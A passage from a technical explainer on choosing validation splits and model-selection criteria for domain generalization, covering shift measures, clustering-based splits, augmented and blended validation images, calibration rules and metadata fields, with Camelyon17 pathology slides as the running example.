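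The method can also take a metadata field in place of the inputs, so developers can use it to check whether the field is too coarse. Suppose the training and test hospitals use the same three scanners in different proportions. If scanners explain the drop in performance, most of it will come from the changed mix of scanners. A large drop among slides from the same scanner means that something else has changed too. The check does not work for the field that defines the split, such as the hospital, because the training and test sets have no values of that field in common.

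To use the method on a test hospital, developers need enough labelled examples from it to evaluate a model, but not as many as they would need to train one. Without these examples, they can break down only the drop in performance from the training hospitals to the validation hospitals.

### Measuring two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues measure diversity shift and correlation shift from the data, without reference to the errors of the model that a developer wants to use. They consider only features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a stain. Let $U$ be the feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets and $B$ those that occur in both. With $p$ and $q$ now the frequencies of a feature value $z$, the two measures are

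$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_U|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_B\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. In the stain example, pale and dark slides each make up half of one dataset and are absent from the other, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Medium slides make up the other half of each dataset. If 50% of them contain tumour in training and 70% in the test, the correlation shift is ½ × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1. The definitions assume that each class is equally common in both datasets, which is true of Camelyon17 but not of camera traps that photograph different animals.

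To estimate the measures, Ye and colleagues train a network to use an example's image and label to predict which dataset it belongs to. They then estimate how often each value of the network's features occurs in each dataset, sort the values into $U$ and $B$, and approximate the two integrals.

On coloured digits, the estimates matched what the researchers had done to the data. When they reversed the link between colour and label, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift was 0.00. When they kept the link and added a new colour, the correlation shift was 0.00 and the diversity shift was 0.93. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was 1.00 for the new colour but 0.01 for the reversed link, so it barely detected the correlation shift.

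Diversity shift dominates in Camelyon17, which fits the view that staining is the main cause, but a new scanner could produce the same result. A validation hospital can also have similar shift values to the test hospital and still be a poor guide to it. For example, if the validation hospital's slides were paler than the training hospitals' and the test hospital's were darker, both would show a large diversity shift, but a model that works on pale slides might still fail on dark ones.

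### Why a coarse field may still be the right one

The new hospitals where a model is installed will differ from those in the training data, including in ways nobody has thought of. Holding out whole hospitals covers some of these differences without anyone having to name them. Koh and colleagues call testing on data from a different hospital, or at least from a different scanner within the same hospital, the gold standard in medical applications.

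Splitting by a suspected cause can go wrong if the suspicion is mistaken. Someone who looked only at the list of wheat sensors would probably have blamed the tractors and rearranged the split around them. The results for each session don't support that explanation.

A finer split can also give a rare cause too much weight. Suppose that one in ten future hospitals uses scanner 2 from the first example. Configuration A would average 88.8% accuracy across hospitals and B 87.6%. A developer who held out scanner 2 would pick B, which is worse at nine hospitals in ten. B would still be better for a developer who wanted to avoid a serious failure at any hospital, since A is only 60% accurate with scanner 2.

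This defence of coarse fields depends on having enough held-out domains. The chance of including scanner 2 is 10% with one randomly chosen validation hospital, 41% with five and 90% with 22. Camelyon17 has one validation hospital, while iWildCam has 32 validation cameras.

Even one hospital can be enough when the candidates differ greatly. Siddique and colleagues compared their network with the convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They chose checkpoints using slides from the training hospitals and used both held-out hospitals only for testing. The table shows the AUROC of each.

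| Network | New slides, training hospitals | WILDS validation hospital | WILDS test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Field | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| Vision transformer | 0.945 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Convolutional network | 0.978 | 0.735 | 0.766 |

Scores on new slides from the training hospitals did not distinguish Evidence Field from the convolutional network. Scores from the validation hospital ranked all three networks in the same order as scores from the test hospital, without any information about scanners or stains. Siddique and colleagues tried four training recipes for their own network and only one for each of the others, so the comparison between designs is uneven. Evidence Field's lead over the convolutional network at the validation hospital was also 0.20, much larger than the differences developers usually have to judge between hyperparameter settings.

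## What can be done when the metadata are too coarse?

A developer whose records name only the hospital can still split the slides by how they look, alter the validation images to imitate a shift, or judge candidate models by more than their accuracy. The developer can also go back to the files and record more metadata.

| Approach | Domain labels | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering split | optional | a feature vector for every example |
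| Augmented validation | no | a list of realistic ways to alter an example |
| Mix-up validation | no | examples that still make sense when averaged |
| Stability criteria | usually | features or probabilities from every candidate model |
| Finer fields | the new field supplies them | the original files, or people who know how the data were made |

### Splitting by clusters

Napoli and White designed a split that makes the validation set as different as possible from the training set. It follows the logic of distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case in a set of possible distributions. Here the set $Q$ contains the acceptable ways to divide the labelled data into a training set $T$ and a validation set $V$. If $R(\theta,V)$ is the error of candidate $\theta$ on $V$, the aim is

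$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\{T,V\}\in Q} R(\theta,V).$$

Solving this directly would be expensive, because the hardest split depends on the model and the model depends on the split. Napoli and White therefore fix one hard split before the hyperparameter search begins. To find it, they use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$R(\theta,V)\le R(\theta,T)+\text{MMD}(T,V)+\lambda.$$

The term $\lambda$ depends on how flexible the models are and on how well a single ideal model could do on both sets. MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors of the two sets, so moving the sets apart raises the upper bound on the validation error. The error need not reach that bound, and $R(\theta,T)$ also changes with the split. The approach assumes that a model that handles the largest difference within the training data will handle whatever is different at a new hospital.

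The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a network on all the labelled data except the test domain, and take its internal features for each example. The prediction is computed from these features, so a large difference between two sets of features is one that the network has not learned to ignore.
2. Choose the share $h$ of examples to hold out, such as 20%, and start from an initial division.
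3. Calculate the average feature vector, or centroid, of each set, and the distance from every example to both centroids.
4. Reassign the examples so that their total distance to their own centroid is as small as possible, with exactly a share $h$ of each class in the validation set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

This is k-means clustering with two clusters and fixed class shares. The developer can also fix the share of each class within each hospital. Without any constraint on classes, the algorithm might put all the tumours in one cluster.

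Step 4 is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. Its solution here is always in whole numbers, so no example ends up partly in each set. With two clusters, sorting gives the same answer. It ranks the examples in each class by their distance to the validation centroid minus their distance to the training centroid, and holds out the share $h$ with the lowest values. Napoli and White solve the programme twice, once with each cluster as the validation set, and keep the better result. The procedure always stops, but it may stop at the best among neighbouring splits rather than the best overall.

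### Why clustering maximises the MMD

The scatter of a set, written $SS$, is the sum of squared distances from its examples to its centroid. For $n$ examples in total, Napoli and White derive the identity

$$\lVert\mu_T-\mu_V\rVert^2=\frac{n}{|T|\,|V|}\Big(SS(T\cup V)-SS(T)-SS(V)\Big).$$

The left side is the squared MMD. On the right, the total scatter does not depend on the split, and the constraints fix the sizes of the two sets. Minimizing the scatter within the sets therefore maximizes the MMD.

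Four examples with one feature, whose values are 0, 1, 4 and 5, are enough to check this. Their mean is 2.5 and their total scatter is 17. With two examples in each set, the factor in front is 4/(2 × 2) = 1.

| Split | Scatter within the sets | Squared MMD by the identity | Means of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {4, 5} | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 17 − 1 = 16 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 5} | 8 + 8 = 16 | 17 − 16 = 1 | 2 and 3 |
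| {0, 5} and {1, 4} | 12.5 + 4.5 = 17 | 17 − 17 = 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The squared gap between the means agrees with the identity in every row. If the algorithm starts from the second split, with centroids at 2 and 3, it reaches the first split in one reassignment, because 0 and 1 are closer to 2 while 4 and 5 are closer to 3.

The class constraint can greatly reduce the distance between the two sets. If 0 and 1 are tumour squares and 4 and 5 are normal, each set must contain one tumour square and one normal square. This rules out the first split, and the largest squared MMD still possible is 1.

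In the last row, the MMD is zero even though one set is much more spread out than the other. This happens because the example uses the plain average, which corresponds to a linear kernel. Napoli and White tried both a linear kernel and a Gaussian kernel, which can also detect differences in spread.

### Results on six datasets

The experiment in which leave-one-domain-out validation beat a random split by 0.9 points also included the clustering splits. The table shows average accuracy on the test domains.

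| Dataset | Random split | Leave-one-domain-out | Linear clustering | Kernel clustering | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Humpback whales | 76.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| SVIRO | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| VLCS | 70.7 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 80.3 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 38.7 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
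| Average | 74.7 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

Clustering with either kernel beat the random split on all six datasets. The average gain was 3.0 points with the linear kernel and 2.3 with the Gaussian kernel, each with a standard error of about 0.9 if the results are independent. With the datasets weighted equally, linear clustering closed 55% of the gap between the random split and the oracle, Gaussian clustering closed 47%, and leave-one-domain-out validation closed 28%.

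Clustering's lead over leave-one-domain-out validation is less certain. Napoli and White write in their abstract that clustering "consistently outperforms" other splits, but in discussing the results they put both versions of clustering within the margin of error of leave-one-domain-out validation. They count a difference only when the two 95% intervals do not overlap, which is a strict test. Calculating the difference directly gives linear clustering a lead of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3.9. Nearly all of that lead comes from VLCS and TerraIncognita, and leave-one-domain-out validation did better on PACS.

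On Camelyon17, where each of the five hospitals served as the test hospital in turn, kernel clustering beat the random split by 3.3 points (standard error about 1.2), roughly three quarters of the gap to the oracle. Its 1.7-point lead over a held-out hospital could be chance. These scores are not comparable with the WILDS results for the same slides because the training setup differed.

Kernel clustering also put the training and validation sets much further apart than holding out a hospital did, with an MMD of 0.206 against 0.014. Across the random, mix-up, held-out-hospital and two clustering splits, test accuracy on Camelyon17 rose with MMD. The relationship was also positive on four of the other datasets and negative on PACS, but with five splits per dataset, it was statistically significant only on Camelyon17. Even there, a larger MMD did not always mean higher accuracy. When Napoli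 and White also fixed each hospital's share of the validation set, kernel clustering had nearly twice the MMD of linear clustering but lower accuracy, 85.6% against 86.5%.

### Better selection or better training?

A clustering split changes the training set as well as the validation set. To separate the two effects, Napoli and White trained models on each kind of training set and used the oracle to choose among them. The average was 80.4% after linear clustering, 80.2% after kernel clustering and 80.1% after a random split. Clustering therefore did not harm training, and its gains over the random split came from choosing better models. Withholding a whole domain, by contrast, lowered the oracle's average to 76.9%.

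In the same figures, clustering does worse than a held-out domain when the chosen models are compared with the oracle for their own training set. Models chosen by linear clustering were 2.7 points below the oracle, those chosen by kernel clustering 3.2 points below, and those chosen with a held-out domain only 1.3 points below. On Camelyon17, models chosen with the held-out hospital were as good as the oracle's, so that method's deficit came from training on one fewer hospital.

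By this measure, held-out domains were better than clusters for choosing among candidate models, but the candidates themselves were worse. If a final refit on all domains made up for the lost training data, leave-one-domain-out validation could average about 78.8%, slightly more than linear clustering. This is a rough estimate because Napoli and White did not test a refit.

### Where the clustering split may fail

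Napoli and White looked for cases with a large gap between the random split and the oracle, so the benefit of clustering is probably smaller on a typical dataset. They used one small network, ResNet-18, for every dataset except the whale dataset, and compared ten configurations per search. Zaveri later used four of the same datasets (PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita and SVIRO) but did not test clustering, so those results neither confirm nor contradict its gains.

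The experiments also used domain labels. For VLCS, PACS and TerraIncognita, the split kept each domain's share of every class fixed. When Napoli and White dropped that constraint on VLCS, accuracy with linear clustering fell from 76.9% to 72.4%, close to the 71.3% from a held-out domain, while accuracy with kernel clustering hardly changed. Even without the constraint, DomainBed balanced the training batches by domain. Napoli and White expect similar results where no domain labels exist, but they did not test this.

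The split is less effective when there are many classes, because every class adds a constraint. If each class had only two examples, and one of each had to go into validation, clustering could do no better than a random split that preserves class shares. Napoli and White tested this by giving 8,000 whale recordings artificial classes. The MMD between training and validation was 0.221 with one class, 0.138 with 100 and 0.129 with 500. Beyond about 100 classes, the validation set was no further from the training set than the test set was, which undermines the worst-case argument. iWildCam has 182 classes, which is above that limit, though the limit will differ for other data.

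The clusters may not match the causes of a shift. Among tumour squares, the most distinctive fifth might have an unusual stain, contain a rare type of tissue or simply be out of focus. Napoli and White show that the clusters helped to choose models, but they do not show what the examples in each cluster had in common. Clustering is also limited to the conditions present in the data, so if every training hospital uses the same scanner, no cluster contains slides from another one.

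The algorithm assigns each example separately, so it can put two overlapping squares from one slide on opposite sides of the split. A developer could avoid this by clustering whole slides on their average features, but would then have less control over the proportion of each class on each side.

Napoli and White recommend an in-distribution validation set when the new data are expected to resemble the old. A worst-case split is unsuitable in that case.

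### Other clustering splits

Wecker, Friedrich and Adel (2020), in *ClusterDataSplit*, used clustering to split collections of text so that the validation or test set contains different words from the training set but a similar mix of labels. They demonstrated the method on sentiment analysis and patent classification. They wanted to make evaluation harder, not to choose better hyperparameters.

According to Napoli and White, Wecker and colleagues enforce the constraints greedily, assigning examples without solving for the best overall assignment. Napoli and White ran the greedy algorithm and the linear programme 20 times each on each of four domains. The linear programme's results varied less between runs in every domain, by a factor of about 1,000 in one and less than 2 in another. Its clusters also tended to be tighter, though the total scatter differed by only a percent or two. In this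 comparison, they did not test whether the tighter clusters led to better models.

*GeNeX* (2026) uses a related split but measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and demonstrates it on images of skin cancer. The split is again meant to create a demanding test set. After clustering, the developer can swap a chosen fraction of examples between the two sets to make the shift milder. This could be useful for model selection if the developer finds the worst case unrealistic.

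### Altering the validation images

A hospital with data only from its own patients has no other hospital to hold out. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, proposed a validation set for this situation. They took 76 image alterations from a standard software library, which sorts them into ten groups by type. They made ten copies of each held-out image and applied to each copy a randomly chosen alteration from a different group. This method takes no more examples from the training set than an ordinary validation set would.

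In their tests, the altered images helped most in choosing a training method and its learning rate together. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, the chosen models were 15.4% more accurate in relative terms than those chosen on unaltered images, and reached over 98% of the oracle's accuracy. The gains were much smaller when the method was fixed. Tuning the learning rate on altered images added 1.0 percentage point, a relative gain of 1.6%. Tuning the weight of an extra loss, which trains the network on outlines of the objects, added 2.3 points, a relative gain of 3.9%.

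Much of the difference comes from the candidates. Efthymiadis and colleagues had designed a family of methods that use outlines, and on PACS these methods and their variations ranged from 43.5% to 61.0% accuracy with one network. When candidates differ this widely, a rule that selects the better ones can raise accuracy a great deal. A developer tuning one method should expect a gain closer to the one for the learning rate.

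Their Camelyon17 test used three hospitals for training, without telling the network which hospital each slide came from. The method they chose using the altered images averaged 93.6% at the two other hospitals, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training. Another method from the same family reached 94.4%, so the choice was good but not the best available.

Validation on altered images becomes misleading when the training images have had the same alterations. Efthymiadis and colleagues found that it gave too high a score to an earlier method called ACVC, and they suspect this overlap was the cause. To avoid it, they train with half of the groups of alterations and validate with the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. The final model can train with all ten groups.

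The alterations also have to resemble the real shift. Changing colours or adding blur may imitate a different scanner, but it will not produce a type of tumour that is new to the hospital. The alterations also will not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut such as surgical ink unless one of them happens to remove the ink.

An experiment on incomplete time series gives some idea of how much harm a poorly matched imitation can do. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) deleted values from the validation data in a different pattern from the one in the test data. This changed the choice of classifier in about a third of cases. The new choice was worse in 58.3% of those cases, better in 37.3% and equally accurate in the rest. The mismatch therefore led to a worse choice in roughly one in five of all cases and, by luck, a better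 one in roughly one in eight.

### Blending the validation images

Mix-up creates new examples by averaging existing ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, adapted it for validation by blending only examples of the same class, so the label of the result is not in doubt:

$$\tilde x=w\,x_i+(1-w)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=y_i=y_j.$$

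The weight $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues argue that if the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, blended examples can represent it better than a random sample, whose proportions are fixed.

This argument confuses mixing slides from different hospitals with blending individual images. If a new hospital's slides are a mixture of those from two training hospitals, some resemble the first hospital's slides and others the second's. A blended image looks like a double exposure, which neither hospital would produce. The theory also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

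Blending may suit some measurements better than photographs. Lu and colleagues mainly tested it on three collections of wearable-sensor readings from people walking, sitting or exercising. With DANN, average accuracy on these collections rose by 7.1, 3.7 and 5.7 points, but these gains combine the effects of the blended validation set and a new training method that also uses blended data. In a separate test on two of the collections, the blended validation set raised accuracy on average but slightly lowered it on some tasks. On the image collection PACS, the combined gain was only 0.9 points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that direct blending cannot ensure good results on images, and they expect it to struggle when the new domain is far from all the training domains.

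Napoli and White tested mix-up validation without the new training method. It averaged 75.2% on their six datasets, 0.5 points above the random split, a difference well within the uncertainty. The purple digits in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues were also a blend of the training colours. Scores on those digits were good for rejecting failed models but poor for ranking the best ones.

### Judging stability as well as accuracy

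Another approach keeps an ordinary validation set and changes the score. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, add a penalty for features that differ between the training domains:

$$\text{score}=0.8\times\text{classification loss}+0.2\times\text{MMD between domains}.$$

Lyu and colleagues select the model with the lowest score. A network that ignored its input would produce the same features for every image and have an MMD of zero, so the score has to depend mostly on the classification loss. They also consider only models whose classification loss lies between the 5th and 50th percentiles for their configuration.

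The justification for the score is a theorem about the smallest difference between domains that a model can achieve while keeping its classification loss below a limit. This smallest difference cannot shrink as the limit gets stricter, but it can stay the same, so the theorem does not prove that an accurate model must have features that differ more between domains.

They applied the score to 12 training methods on three datasets. The averages below are new calculations from their results.

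| Dataset | Methods that did better | Average with ordinary ID validation | Average with the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Colored MNIST, hardest domain | 9 of 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

On PACS the average fell even though most methods improved, because three of them lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. The gain on Colored MNIST has little practical value, since guessing would score about 50%. Lyu and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 because they judged that the classification loss matters more, and they have no automatic way to set it for a new dataset. The penalty also needs domain labels, so a coarse hospital field limits it just as it limits validation on a held-out hospital.

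The rule that Zaveri fixed in advance is also a stability criterion because it penalises accuracy that varies between held-out domains. Zaveri later grouped the rule's 14 choices by their rank in ID validation. Of the eight ranked second to eighth, five did better than the ID choice and three did worse. All six ranked ninth to sixteenth did worse. The groups are small and Zaveri formed them after seeing the results, but they suggest caution about giving up much ID accuracy for stability.

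Calibration is a third measure of stability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when calibration was the only criterion on Office-Home, two calibration measures selected the checkpoint from before training began in about 95% of runs. These checkpoints were 2% to 3% accurate at best. An untrained network gives every class a similar low probability and is right about that often, so its calibration is excellent.

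Their own rule first keeps the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, then picks the one with the best-calibrated probabilities. In 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita, calibration on the test domains improved. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. The rule therefore helps when someone needs trustworthy probabilities, but there is no clear evidence that it finds more accurate models. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) likewise found no stable advantage from using calibration to choose among models for artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photos.

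Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that chooses a checkpoint using only the training domains. If two checkpoints disagree about an image, a new domain could consist entirely of that image, with whichever label makes the chosen checkpoint wrong. This limit applies to clustering, alterations and blending, so each can work only if the new domain is related to the old ones in the way the method assumes.

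### Recording finer fields

A developer who suspects a particular cause can add it to the metadata. Sometimes the information is already recorded, as image files often store the device model and the date. The WILDS software can combine several recorded fields into one set of groups.

Combining metadata fields gives finer groups only if the fields vary separately. In Camelyon17, each centre's slides went through one scanner, so combining centre and scanner produces the same five groups as centre alone. Someone would have to scan the same slides on two machines to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the stain.

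Researchers can compute other metadata fields from the examples. Napoli and White suggest measuring colour in stained tissue, brightness and contrast in photographs, the background in camera-trap images, and microphone gain or background noise in sound recordings. They propose clustering the examples by these measurements instead of by a network's general features. They did not test this, so the only support for it is reasoning about causes.

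A developer can do the clustering split by hand when it uses a single measurement. Suppose the developer has 400 tumour squares and 600 normal ones, measures how dark each is, and wants to hold out 20%. With a linear kernel, the algorithm will hold out either the darkest or the palest fifth of each class. If it holds out the darkest, the validation set contains 80 tumour squares and 120 normal ones. Unlike with a cluster in a network's feature space, the developer knows what this set tests, which is how a model handles darker slides than it was trained on. The developer can then repeat the test with the palest fifth.

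A measurement can also pick up the wrong thing. Densely packed tumour cells look darker too, so the darkest tumour squares might contain the most tumour and be the easiest to recognise. Looking at a sample of the held-out squares would reveal this.

Each added field also makes the groups smaller. Five hospitals, three shades of stain and two classes give 30 combinations, and some may contain only a few slides. A developer can keep the groups larger by holding out one field at a time and comparing the scores.

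With labelled data from several hospitals, the developer can check whether a new field is worth using. The developer sets one hospital aside and uses data from the others to choose one model with the new split and another with an ordinary ID validation set. The two models are then compared on the hospital set aside, and the process is repeated for each hospital. With only five hospitals, the result will be rough. Trying many fields will also produce one that looks good by chance, so it is better to decide on one or two beforehand.
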